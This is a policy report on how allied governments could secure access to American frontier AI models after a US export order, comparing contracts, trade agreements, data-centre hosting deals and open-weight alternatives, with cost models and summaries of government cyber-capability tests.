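Most commercial contracts contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a company that cannot perform because of an event outside its control. A fire at a data centre would normally qualify, but strong demand from other customers would not. After a fire, the developer would still have to divide the remaining capacity among its customers. US law on the sale of goods lets a seller do this in any fair and reasonable way, and even include regular customers who have no contract. Inference is probably a service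 rather than a good, so it is uncertain how far that rule applies. An ally should therefore specify its share of the remaining capacity in the contract.

A government order is much harder to guard against. Force majeure clauses usually cover it, and a compliance clause often lets the provider suspend any service that has become illegal. Even without such clauses, US contract law generally excuses a company that has to obey the government. If officials use the Defense Production Act to put their own order first, the Act protects the developer from claims by displaced customers.

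A notice period would not have helped in June either, because Anthropic would have had to break the law to keep a promise of 90 days' notice. Notice is more useful when a developer wants to retire a model or move its chips to training.

A contract can still limit the damage from an order. The developer could promise a refund, immediate access to its older models and help with moving to another supplier. It could also promise to restore service to allied customers as soon as the law allows, without serving waiting American customers first.

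Leicht thinks ordinary contracts are too volatile for a country to rely on, because young AI companies keep changing their prices and products. *Import Imperatives* proposes a framework agreement between each government and the leading developers. The government would buy some capacity for its own use and negotiate minimum guarantees for the developers' contracts with private companies in its country. A small Portuguese manufacturer could then get terms it could not negotiate alone.

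Leicht also recommends buying inference from several places, such as the Gulf, Norway and local data centres, so that no single company or power grid can interrupt the whole supply. This is sensible protection against a local failure, but it does little against a US order if all the data centres run American models.

### Licence exceptions for named allies

The United States could add a standing exception to its export rules to cover the use of American models in named allied countries. Since 2011, a similar exception, called Strategic Trade Authorization, has let exporters send many controlled goods to a few dozen countries without individual licences. In 2024, the US also removed many licence requirements for Australia and Britain to support AUKUS.

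A British exception would help protect access from new US security controls. In June, Lutnick told Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national", in a letter quoted by RUSI. If a British exception had been in force, the US government would have had to decide explicitly that British users were also too risky. An exception would not help in a shortage, because permission to serve British customers does not oblige Anthropic to provide the computing power.

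It might have made that decision anyway, since the Commerce Department can withdraw an exception without notice or override it by letter. Licensing policy can change quickly in either direction. In 2025, the US imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 chips for China and later reversed it, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recounts.

A better exception would limit how officials can suspend it. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation with allies, exemptions for them and remedies when access stops. Congress could make these conditions binding, for instance by letting an emergency suspension expire after 14 days unless officials justify renewing it. Such a law would still have allowed most of the June shutdown, and would mainly stop a temporary measure from becoming permanent.

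The exception would also need a workable way to identify British or Japanese users. Approving organisations, as Lutnick did for American ones in June, would be easier than checking each user's nationality. Allied companies could qualify if they met common security standards.

Chicago Policy Review argues for an exchange in which allies would accept cybersecurity standards, incident reporting and limits on sharing access with others. In return, the US would explain when it might restrict their access and how it would protect them from abrupt withdrawal. G7 leaders discussed similar access for "trusted partners" in June, but the US announced no lasting exception for allies before it lifted the controls.

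### Agreements on equal treatment

Trade agreements often require a country to treat foreign companies no worse than its own. These clauses mostly protect foreign sellers, but an ally that wants access to a frontier model is a foreign buyer. The ally would need a clause limiting how far the United States can put its own users first.

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) had a sharing rule of this kind for energy. If Canada restricted oil or gas exports because of a shortage, it had to keep offering the United States the same proportion of its total supply as in the previous three years. It also could not charge Americans more through export taxes or minimum prices. NAFTA limited the usual national security exception mainly to military supply, armed conflict and nuclear matters. The agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 dropped the sharing rule.

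If allies had used 25% of American inference over the previous three years, a similar clause would entitle them to 25 of the 100 units in the earlier example, compared with 10 under the home-first rule. NAFTA's clause restricted governments, but companies do most AI rationing, so the US would also have to require developers to treat equivalent allied and American customers equally and to give inspectors enough data to check.

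The clause's security exception would determine whether it survived a government order. The US is very unlikely to sign an agreement that forces it to keep a dangerous hacking model on sale abroad, but it might accept a rule that security restrictions must apply equally to American and allied users who pose the same risk. The June order would have broken that rule, but temporarily withdrawing the model from everyone would not have.

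Enforcing an equal-treatment clause would be slow, because an arbitration panel typically takes many months to reach a decision. Allies could then retaliate with tariffs, but they could not restore their own access to the model. A US president can also withdraw from many agreements without a vote in Congress. The clause would therefore be most useful for stopping a lasting policy of putting domestic users first.

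### Security-of-supply arrangements

The Pentagon can already move some allied orders up the queue. It has signed security-of-supply arrangements with more than a dozen countries, including Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India. An allied defence ministry waiting for an American part can ask the Pentagon for help. If US officials agree that the order supports American national defence, they can give it a priority rating under the Defense Production Act. In return, the ally helps Pentagon orders get priority from its own companies, often through a voluntary code of conduct.

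The arrangements could probably cover inference as well as aircraft parts, since the Act applies to services and to assistance to critical infrastructure abroad. An allied defence ministry or power company could qualify, but a furniture maker almost certainly could not.

The normal process might be too slow for a cyberattack that lasts three days. Each ally could agree with the Pentagon in advance on a list of defenders, a maximum amount of inference for each and the events that would trigger priority. Officials would then only have to confirm that an attack was under way. If the defenders needed 1 of the 100 units in the worked example, American users would hardly notice.

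These arrangements are non-binding, so Washington could refuse an ally's request or put its own rated orders first. A priority rating also would not replace an export licence. If the Commerce Department banned foreign access to a model, the Polish grid operator could not use it even with a priority rating.

Even so, this may be the easiest design to extend. The officials, legal powers and relationships already exist, and the Pentagon benefits because it buys parts from allied companies. A new annex for cyber defence would be a much smaller request than equal access for a whole economy.

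### A joint body to divide capacity

Several governments could create a body that declares a shortage and gives each member a share of the available inference, as the oil treaty did for oil. Developers would report their capacity and demand to the body in confidence. Once the shortfall passed an agreed level, the body would tell developers how much to serve in each country, perhaps in proportion to recent use.

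The United States would gain little from sharing its companies' whole output in this way, and it would have to give the body legal authority over those companies. None of the five Pax Silica working groups has that task. A body limited to emergency cyber defence would be far more realistic.

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each contributed 1% of their inference capacity, the pool would total about 22,500 H100-equivalents, based on estimates for December 2025. It would have enough memory for roughly 320 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 at two bytes per weight. Members could direct this capacity to whichever hospitals or power companies were under attack, and the developers could sell it to other customers when there was no emergency.

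The pool would help in a shortage because its capacity would already be set aside. It would work during a government order only if the US had agreed in advance to exempt it. Other members could not make up the loss as oil producers can, because they have no frontier models to contribute.

### Joint purchasing

Allied governments could also buy capacity together. A joint contract would stop them from bidding against one another and would give smaller countries the same terms as Germany or Japan. The buyers could promise several years of payments before a developer orders new chips, when they have the most influence.

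Reserving the same 22,500 H100-equivalents all year would cost about $490 million at an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour. The developer would charge extra for its model and staff. The chip rental comes to about 65 cents per person across the 760 million people of the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia. A reserve for critical defenders is affordable, though supplying whole economies would cost far more.

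The buyers would have to agree in advance how to divide the capacity among themselves. Otherwise they would get a place in the American queue and then argue over it during an emergency. They could set fixed shares and keep a small common reserve for whichever member is under attack.

Joint purchasing gives no legal protection against a US order, and one order could stop service to every member. But the order would do the US government more political damage, because it would be breaking a promise to all the members at once.

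Some writers want allies to pool their bargaining power as well as their money. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj describes a proposal Judith Dada made in the Economist after the June shutdown. The Netherlands would contribute its influence over chip-making machines, South Korea its memory chips, Japan its semiconductor equipment, and Canada and Norway their energy. Together, these countries might persuade Washington to guarantee them access. But guywj concedes that such a coalition would be politically hard to build, because companies in one country would have to risk sales to secure AI for another.

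### Comparing the designs

The table assumes that each agreement contains the terms described above.

| | Reserved-capacity contract | Licence exception | Equal-treatment agreement | Security-of-supply arrangement | Joint allocation body | Joint purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | Only if it covers future models | Helps if export controls cause the delay | Equal, apart from security exceptions | Little help | Little help | Only if it covers future models |
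| Capability and safeguards | As negotiated | Permits the same version | Equal, apart from security exceptions | Little help | As negotiated | As negotiated |
| Quantity | Fixed amount | No help | Proportional share | Priority for defence and critical services | Agreed share | Fixed amount |
| Price | Fixed in advance | No help | Equal | No help | Only if members set rules | Fixed, perhaps with a discount |
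| Protection against withdrawal | Against the developer only | Against export controls, until the US withdraws it | Moderate | Little | Little without a US exemption | Against the developer, with a higher political cost for the US |
| Cost to domestic users | Up to the size of the reserve | Almost none | A large part of any shortage | Very small | Small for a defence pool, large for a whole economy | Up to the size of the reserve |
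| Enforceability | Courts can award damages | Weak unless Congress makes it law | Arbitration and trade retaliation | Voluntary | Depends on the treaty and national laws | Courts can award damages |
| Speed | Months to negotiate, then immediate | Months by regulation, longer by law | Years to negotiate, slow to enforce | Months to extend, then days if approved in advance | Years to create | Perhaps a year to negotiate, then immediate |

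An equal-treatment agreement covers the most measures of parity, but it would be among the hardest to negotiate and enforce. A reserved-capacity contract combined with a licence exception would give critical defenders most of the same protection, with little loss to Americans. Ordinary companies would still need to compete for most of their capacity.

### Binding the US government

The main objection to these designs is that no contract can bind the developer's own government. Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours, and a stronger contract with an allied bank would not have changed that. Buying through a different cloud company would not have helped either. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers on the major cloud platforms lost the models at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic.

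One option is a contract that requires the provider to contest any government order to suspend service. In April 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised that if any government ordered the company to stop cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest such a measure", in court if necessary. Microsoft said it would put this promise in its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It also planned to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and arrange for European partners to continue operations if it lost in court.

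The pledge is stronger than an ordinary compliance clause, because a government could hold Microsoft to it. But Microsoft did not promise to disobey an order during the lawsuit, so European customers would lose service in the meantime unless a judge suspended the order. Export-control cases are hard to win, and even a fairly quick court could take longer than the 18 days the June controls lasted.

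A pledge about Microsoft's cloud does not guarantee access to another company's model. If Anthropic withdrew Claude, Microsoft could not offer it even if its European data centres stayed open. Microsoft's backup plan would protect a frontier model only if someone outside the United States held a copy of the weights and had permission to run it. Developers would resist this because the weights could be stolen, and the US government might prohibit it.

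Congress can also bind the US government by passing a law that restricts when officials may suspend allied access, and a court can enforce that law. A future Congress could repeal it, but its members would have to vote publicly, which is much harder than sending a letter to one company. This is the strongest legal reply to the objection, although there is little sign that Congress is ready to pass such a law.

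Agreements can also discourage the US from cutting off an ally. If the ally shares details of cyberattacks, enforces chip controls and supplies parts to the Pentagon in return for model access, the US has something to lose by breaking its promise. Scott and Pan think the US should give partners better assurances of continuity because many of them fear an American "kill switch". But an administration that believes a model is dangerous may accept the loss of trust, at least for a few weeks.

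Woodward and Rogoyski consider whether the June order was an aberration, but they expect governments to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. They therefore recommend that allies negotiate access and also have a fallback they can run themselves. Leicht has moved further towards self-reliance, arguing in a podcast interview that Reed summarises that middle powers should band together to build their own frontier models.

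## Financial modelling: hosting data centres in exchange for access

Hosting American data centres would give an ally physical control over chips that a developer needs, which a contract alone cannot provide. In *Cut Off*, Leicht proposes that the ally offer land, electricity and fast permits in exchange for the developer's guarantee that the ally will always have access to its frontier models. If the developer breaks its promise, the ally can cut off the electricity, leaving the owners with an expensive building that earns nothing.

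Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a country able to get a gigawatt of data centre capacity running within one to two years could probably get access equal to the US commercial market's in exchange for hosting it. Leicht would rather allies negotiate with developers than with the US government, which tends to bring in unrelated disputes. In December 2025, for instance, the US brought up food safety standards during talks on its technology deal with Britain.

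Developers have their own reasons to build data centres abroad. Doing so would spread their political and military risks over several countries, and data centres have become unpopular at home. *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake* (Combs, 2026) reports that, days after the November 2026 midterm elections, OpenAI promised to change how it builds them. But Leicht doubts that developers can diversify into countries where a data centre takes four years to build.

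### What a year's delay costs

The best public evidence on what developers want from a host is a financial model that Phillips-Robins and colleagues published in June 2026. It estimates the lifetime value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in Australia, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States. The inputs are the costs of chips, construction, cooling, electricity and staff, along with taxes, building time and revenue over 12 years. In simplified form, the value is

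$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{12} \frac{C_t}{1.06^t} + \frac{8E}{1.06^{12}}$$

C_t is the cash the data centre generates in year t, and E is its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The second term stands for what the business is still worth after 12 years. The 1.06 reflects a financing cost of about 6% a year after inflation, so a dollar earned in year 12 counts for about half as much as a dollar today.

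The American data centre is worth roughly $10 billion. Each of these changes would reduce that value:

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | about $550 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | about $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to the buyer | $172 million |

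The cost of a year's delay comes almost entirely from the 6% rate, since delaying $10 billion by a year at 6% reduces its value by about $570 million. A developer in a close race would probably lose more, because the calculation values chips at their rental price and so leaves out the customers it would lose if a rival released a better model in the meantime.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative. Much of the relevant data is private, and they have only moderate-to-low confidence in building times outside the United States. They also assume that a data centre earns the same revenue everywhere, although cloud prices in South Korea were 23% higher in early 2026. Small differences in revenue could change the ranking, because 5% more revenue would raise the value by about 8.5%, and the top-ranked UAE leads the United States by only 3.5%.

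### What an ally should offer

On these figures, allies would probably do better to compete more on speed than on cheap power. If doubling the price of electricity costs an operator $441 million, halving it should save only about $220 million, less than half the value of opening a year sooner. Leicht mentions subsidised electricity as one possible offer, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues think such subsidies would probably waste public money. India's 20-year tax holiday could save an eligible 100-megawatt data centre more than half a billion dollars, which is comparable to the value of opening a year sooner, but the Indian treasury bears the cost.

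Many allies are already at a financial disadvantage because their data centres take longer to build. A typical British project takes ten months longer than an American one, which puts it at a disadvantage of roughly $450 million. Germany's 18 extra months cost about $800 million. A developer will not pay for a slower site that comes with an access guarantee when it can build sooner in Texas without one.

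An ally's bargaining position improves if American data centre projects slow down. A one-year delay would move the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Local opposition to data centres in Virginia or Georgia could therefore strengthen Canada's bargaining position more than any Canadian subsidy.

Fast permits also create political problems. Data centres used 23% of Ireland's electricity in 2025, and long queues for power led to a temporary halt on new connections around Dublin (Alexander 2026, *'Completely lacking in teeth'*). Denmark now puts data centres at the back of its queue for power. A government that moves an American data centre to the front may have to justify that decision to local factories that are still waiting.

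### Too late for the present shortage

The table assumes that a project gets approval in December 2026 and reaches full power a year after it starts operating, like the projects in the financial model.

| Country | Months to first operation | First operation | Full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 22 | October 2028 | October 2029 |
| United States | 24 | December 2028 | December 2029 |
| Britain | 34 | October 2029 | October 2030 |
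| South Korea | 40 | April 2030 | April 2031 |
| Germany | 42 | June 2030 | June 2031 |

The estimates leave out early work on land and planning, so the real wait may be longer. Some projects go much faster. Amazon and Anthropic got nearly 500 megawatts running in Indiana within 18 months, but even at that speed, a project approved in December 2026 would not open until mid-2028.

An ally's influence also depends on how much of the company's total capacity it hosts. A 100-megawatt data centre would have been about 5% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, measured by power. If OpenAI reaches 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, as some forecasters expect, the same data centre will be 2% or less. An ally that wants lasting influence has to keep adding capacity, and its share will shrink if new sites are delayed waiting for a grid connection.

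Hosting also does not ease a shortage of chips. If chips are the limit, a new German data centre would give Germany bargaining power but would not increase the world's supply of inference.

### Cutting the power

Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the revenue of a new 100-megawatt data centre at nearly $200 million a month. They assume that each chip rents for $10 an hour and is in use 70% of the time. With about 730 hours in a month, this implies around 39,000 chips:

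$$39{,}000 \times \$10 \times 0.7 \times 730 \approx \$199 \text{ million}$$

A three-month shutdown would therefore cost the operator about $600 million in revenue and save less than $30 million on electricity, which costs less than 5% of revenue. The loss is more than three times that of opening three months late. A late opening mostly postpones income, and the owner may not have paid for the chips yet. In a shutdown, the chips keep ageing and lose one-sixteenth of their expected four-year working life.

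The threat is strongest during a shortage, when the operator has no spare chips elsewhere to move its customers to. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, with 100 units of capacity, has promised 20 of them to an ally. If the ally hosts 20 units, the developer gains nothing by breaking the promise, because it could give the ally's 20 units to American users but would lose 20 when the power went off. If the ally hosts only 5, the developer comes out 15 units ahead.

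So an ally should aim to host at least as much compute as its own users need. By the earlier estimate, allied users used about 0.56 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. Those would draw about 0.6 gigawatts, the capacity of six such data centres. Matching American use per person would have required more than 20 data centres, and demand has grown a lot since.

An ally may find it hard to carry out a threat to shut down a data centre. Many developers use gas turbines on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection, and others keep diesel generators as a backup. If an ally allows on-site power for the sake of speed, it can no longer shut down the data centre just by cutting grid power. It would have to stop the gas supply or withdraw an operating permit, and the company could challenge that in court.

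The host would lose less money at first than the operator. Its power companies would lose less than $30 million in sales over the three months, and the government would lose some tax revenue. Local hospitals and firms would also lose service if they relied on those chips. The bigger cost would come later, when other investors who doubted that their own data centres were safe could demand higher returns or build elsewhere. The operator could also claim compensation under an investment treaty.

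A milder threat would be more believable. Developers usually build large sites in phases, so a host could approve the grid connection for each phase only if the developer was still keeping its promise. Refusing the next 100 megawatts would hurt the developer's growth without interrupting services that hospitals already rely on.

### When the order comes from Washington

Hosting has the same weakness as a contract. Cutting power to a data centre would punish the company, but the order to end access may come from the company's government. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the June order disproportionate but still obeyed it. If Britain had been able to shut down an Anthropic data centre, the company would have had to choose between losing it and breaking American law, and would almost certainly have obeyed the law.

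Leicht replies that hosting would give American companies a reason to lobby for the ally. Anthropic, Nvidia and other firms with money in British data centres would tell officials that they did not want to default on their contracts, and would ask for an exemption for Britain. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that such exemptions are not especially rare and that an ally may need only one person in the room with a reason to speak up for it.

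Tom Reed, the interviewer, doubted that this would count for much. Reed cited a Wired report that the June order was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that US officials linked to China. In a case like that, officials might ignore the companies. Leicht accepted that hosting is mainly insurance against economic restrictions, such as a rule that serves American businesses first. For the most sensitive models, an ally would also need to satisfy American security requirements.

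That is a fair description of what lobbying can do. Nvidia helped defeat the GAIN AI Act, which dealt with chip sales. But in June the order stopped Anthropic's sales of Fable 5 in America as well as abroad. The prospect of losing those sales did not prevent the order, though it may have helped to shorten it.

The amount at stake also matters. A three-month shutdown of 100 megawatts would cost Anthropic about 3.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Shutting down a gigawatt would cost about 35%, enough to make the company fight hard. American users would also be affected if their requests ran on the hosted chips, which would give the US government a more direct reason to compromise.

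Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this kind of influence to that of OPEC, the group of oil exporters. They think a country or bloc with even a single-digit share of the world's compute could do real harm by credibly threatening to take it offline. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists the same influence as a danger to the United States, because a host could use it in a diplomatic dispute and moving the data centres would be very expensive. The more effective an ally's threat is, the less willing Washington will be to let companies build there. An agreement that allows shutdowns only in response to a clear breach of the access guarantee might reassure both sides.

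An ally would also need guarantees from both the data centre's owner and the model's developer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so a power cut could hurt an owner that has no say over who gets access to the model. The owner would probably want the developer to cover its losses.

### What the host does not get

As with the Frankfurt data centre described earlier, the host would not own the chips or the model and would need a law or contract to claim any of the output. It could still inspect the site and require the operator to use local partners and store certain data locally. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it is easier to negotiate with a company that has invested in a country than with one that serves it from another continent. Local hosting may also shorten the delay between request and reply, which matters for industrial robots or live translation but makes little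 difference to most current uses.

The developer would still control updates. If it stopped sending new versions, the old model might keep running for a while but would soon fall behind the frontier. The host would also need new hardware. If chips last four years, it would have to replace all of them twice in 12 years, and the US government could require an export licence for either replacement. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* concludes that national data centres only move a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another.

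Hosting could still be useful after a cut-off, because the host could use the chips to run open-weight models. It would need to have arranged in advance a legal right to keep the chips running and staff who could operate them without the American owner.

### Keeping the weights safe abroad

Every foreign data centre that runs a model holds a copy of its weights, which creates another place they could be stolen from. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* considers AI data centres likely targets for China and Russia, which might want to steal the technology or sabotage systems that armies and power grids depend on. Leicht warns in *Cut Off* that many countries have not begun to think about securing their data centres.

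Lawfare suggests basic standards for who may enter the data centre, how the operator screens staff and how it checks new hardware. Companies should also know who else rents space there. A developer that chose a shared data centre in Kuala Lumpur only for its low price could lose far more through theft than it saved on rent.

Technical measures can reduce the risk further. A developer can encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can unlock them, and keep the keys in the United States. It can also monitor outgoing traffic for a copy of the model, which would be far larger than text replies. However, these measures weaken the host's position, because a government that seized the building would have chips and encrypted files but no working model.

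Local law is another concern because, as Brookings points out, even a close ally may have powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. Before a developer moved its best model to Germany, it would probably want a promise that German agencies would not demand the weights. Brookings treats training and research sites as especially sensitive. This suggests that an ally will find it easier to host inference for ordinary customers, which is the capacity an access guarantee requires.

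No security standard can fully protect a data centre from war. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues left the war out of their main ranking but tested its effects. A prolonged conflict that delayed construction by a year and raised building and insurance costs would move the UAE from first place to sixth. Canada or Finland could be safer for developers, even if construction there were slower.

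### Projects under way

The largest foreign project is in Abu Dhabi, although the UAE is a US partner and not a treaty ally. According to CNAS, the two countries agreed in May 2025 to build a five-gigawatt campus, alongside a deal for 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. One gigawatt of the campus is for Stargate UAE, one of OpenAI's data-centre projects. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts are complete and testing has begun. That is about 19 months after the announcement, so the estimate of 22 months to first operation looks reasonable despite the war.

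Hosting the full campus could take as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. But the country could not ask for much in return. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that even persuading Washington to export the chips had been difficult. The UAE has since reached other agreements with OpenAI on energy, investment and public services, and regional funds have reportedly discussed joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

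| Host | Project | Status | Known promise of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Stargate UAE, one gigawatt | First 200 megawatts built | None |
| Saudi Arabia | Company deals worth more than $80 billion | Announced in May 2025 | None |
| Norway | Formerly Stargate Norway | Microsoft has taken over much of the project | None |
| Britain | Stargate UK | OpenAI pulled back, citing copyright and energy prices | None |
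| Malaysia | Two data centres run by Australia's Firmus | OpenAI has a multi-year contract for capacity | None |

Leicht said in June 2026 that no such deal yet guaranteed access to frontier models, partly because governments had negotiated the early ones before they saw the need. The Malaysian contract came later, but DealStreetAsia's *Nvidia-backed Firmus signs deal with OpenAI for Malaysia data centre capacity* describes an ordinary purchase of computing power, in which Malaysia supplies the site and OpenAI is the customer. Contracts are usually private, so any of these projects could include an unannounced promise of access. However, the host's businesses could not plan around a secret promise, so it would do little to reassure them.

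Britain has attracted a lot of American money without a public guarantee. Macfarlanes' *Data centres at the intersection of sovereignty and innovation* lists £22 billion from Microsoft and £5 billion from Google, among other investments. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (October 2026) sets out what the government wants in return. It estimates that Britain needs six gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030, partly to have "secure access to AI models locally". At the typical British pace, a project would have to start by about February 2027 to reach full power by the end of 2030.

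The covenant offers strategic data centres help with planning and faster grid connections if they meet five tests. One test is that they provide secure and reliable compute for the National Health Service and other public services, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026). This is closer to an access guarantee than anything in the other projects, but it covers only compute, so a hospital could have all the chips it needed and still lose access to models such as Claude.

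The covenant also sets no penalty for failing a test beyond the loss of government help, which may not matter much to an owner whose data centre already has its grid connection. But the Treasury has not yet defined which data centres are strategic or what further criteria they must meet, so it could still make equal access to frontier models one of those criteria. It could also release grid capacity in stages, so that developers have a reason to keep their word.

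## Capability tests and cost estimates: open models and joint development

An ally that loses access to American models can use open-weight ones instead, which perform about as well as the best closed models did three to seven months earlier. Nobody can take away a copy the ally has downloaded, but the ally needs chips to run it, and the best new open-weight models come from China, which has drafted export controls on AI. Building a competitive model with other countries would remove that dependence, but it would take years and could cost tens of billions of dollars.

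### The July test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well Kimi K3 could hack, using an exploit-writing test and a simulated company network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

The exploit test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model earns credit for each step towards a working attack, such as crashing the program or gaining control of its memory. The last step is to run any code the attacker chooses, which amounts to taking over the target.

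The simulated network has about 20 machines. A model starts with a foothold inside it and tries to complete a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

| Result | GLM-5.2, the previous best open model | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that led to full code execution, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
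| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution, so its 32% came entirely from the earlier steps.

The evaluators called the results preliminary. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so its overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench. Ten attempts on a network are also too few for a precise estimate, since one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a path for the attacker, so even a complete attack is little evidence that the model could breach a well-defended bank.

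The most important caveat for an ally is that the evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards. Claude would refuse some of this work for a German bank with an ordinary account, while Kimi K3 attempted the attacks despite its safeguards. The bank would therefore lose less by switching to Kimi K3 than the scores suggest, though a vetted defender with Mythos 5 would lose more.

Both tests also measure the ability to attack. ExploitBench gives the model a flaw to exploit, but defenders mostly need to find flaws and fix them. Open models may be closer to the frontier on those tasks, since Anthropic's tests in June found that even the older Kimi K2.7 could spot the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report.

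By December the July result was out of date. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, such as real-time antivirus software. On one network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful Kimi attack cost about $42.

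Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few partners on 9 June, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. A Polish power company that never got Mythos 5 therefore waited 148 days for a model with similar hacking ability, and its attackers could download that model on the same day.

Neither model could complete Zero Energy, the hardest of the new networks, but by then frontier models could. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, with safeguards off and some extra starting access.

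### The lag in months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding the first day a public closed model reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

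The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web. Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open models on Raschka's index, so Large 4 is presumably more than three months behind.

These figures change daily. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights were released, and it falls another day behind each day. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, started 95 days behind in late July and was about 195 days behind when K3.1 Pro replaced it. A country that always ran the newest Kimi model would have been almost five months behind, on average, over that period.

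Other measurements give similar results. Epoch AI publishes an average for general ability since January 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matches that model to an older American one. On hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks and simulated networks. Epoch AI also has a separate cyber index, which Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

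| Ability | Open model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | Raschka |
| General | Amazon Ergo | 6 months | Raschka |
| General | Best open models, average for 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 months | AISI |

Benchmarks may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, so the private tests may better reflect what users experience.

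A reasonable estimate is four to six months for general work and five to seven for hacking, if the ally will use Chinese models. Refusing them currently adds about three months.

How much those months of delay matter depends on the work. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) finds that open and closed models can both handle tasks that would take a person up to eight hours. Closed models can also do tasks of 8 to 12 hours, which open ones reach about four months later. The delay matters little for much office work, since an older model is often good enough. Open models can also save money. AISI estimated that a long hacking run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the comparable Claude models.

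The gap in quality can widen quickly after an American release. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on another general index in October, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. By 4 December it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

### Open weights still need chips

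AISI describes an open model as a dependable base that its provider cannot change or retire. Users can also run it without sending data to the developer. But these advantages help an ally only if it has somewhere to run the model.

One copy of Kimi K3 at two bytes per weight needs the memory of about 70 H100s. Those chips would cost about $1.5 million a year at the $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier. A national cyber agency could easily afford several copies.

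Serving a whole economy with an open model would take far more chips. By the earlier estimate, allied users took up about 0.56 million H100-equivalents at the three largest American developers in late 2025. Renting that many would cost about $12 billion a year, if the open model did as much work per chip as the American developers' models. During a shortage, the ally would also have to outbid the American developers that were turning its users away.

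Open models therefore protect an ally much better against a government order than against a lack of chips. An order against Claude would not stop the chips in Frankfurt. But if Amazon or Microsoft owned them, the ally would be relying on another American company, so reserving some capacity with a European one would be safer.

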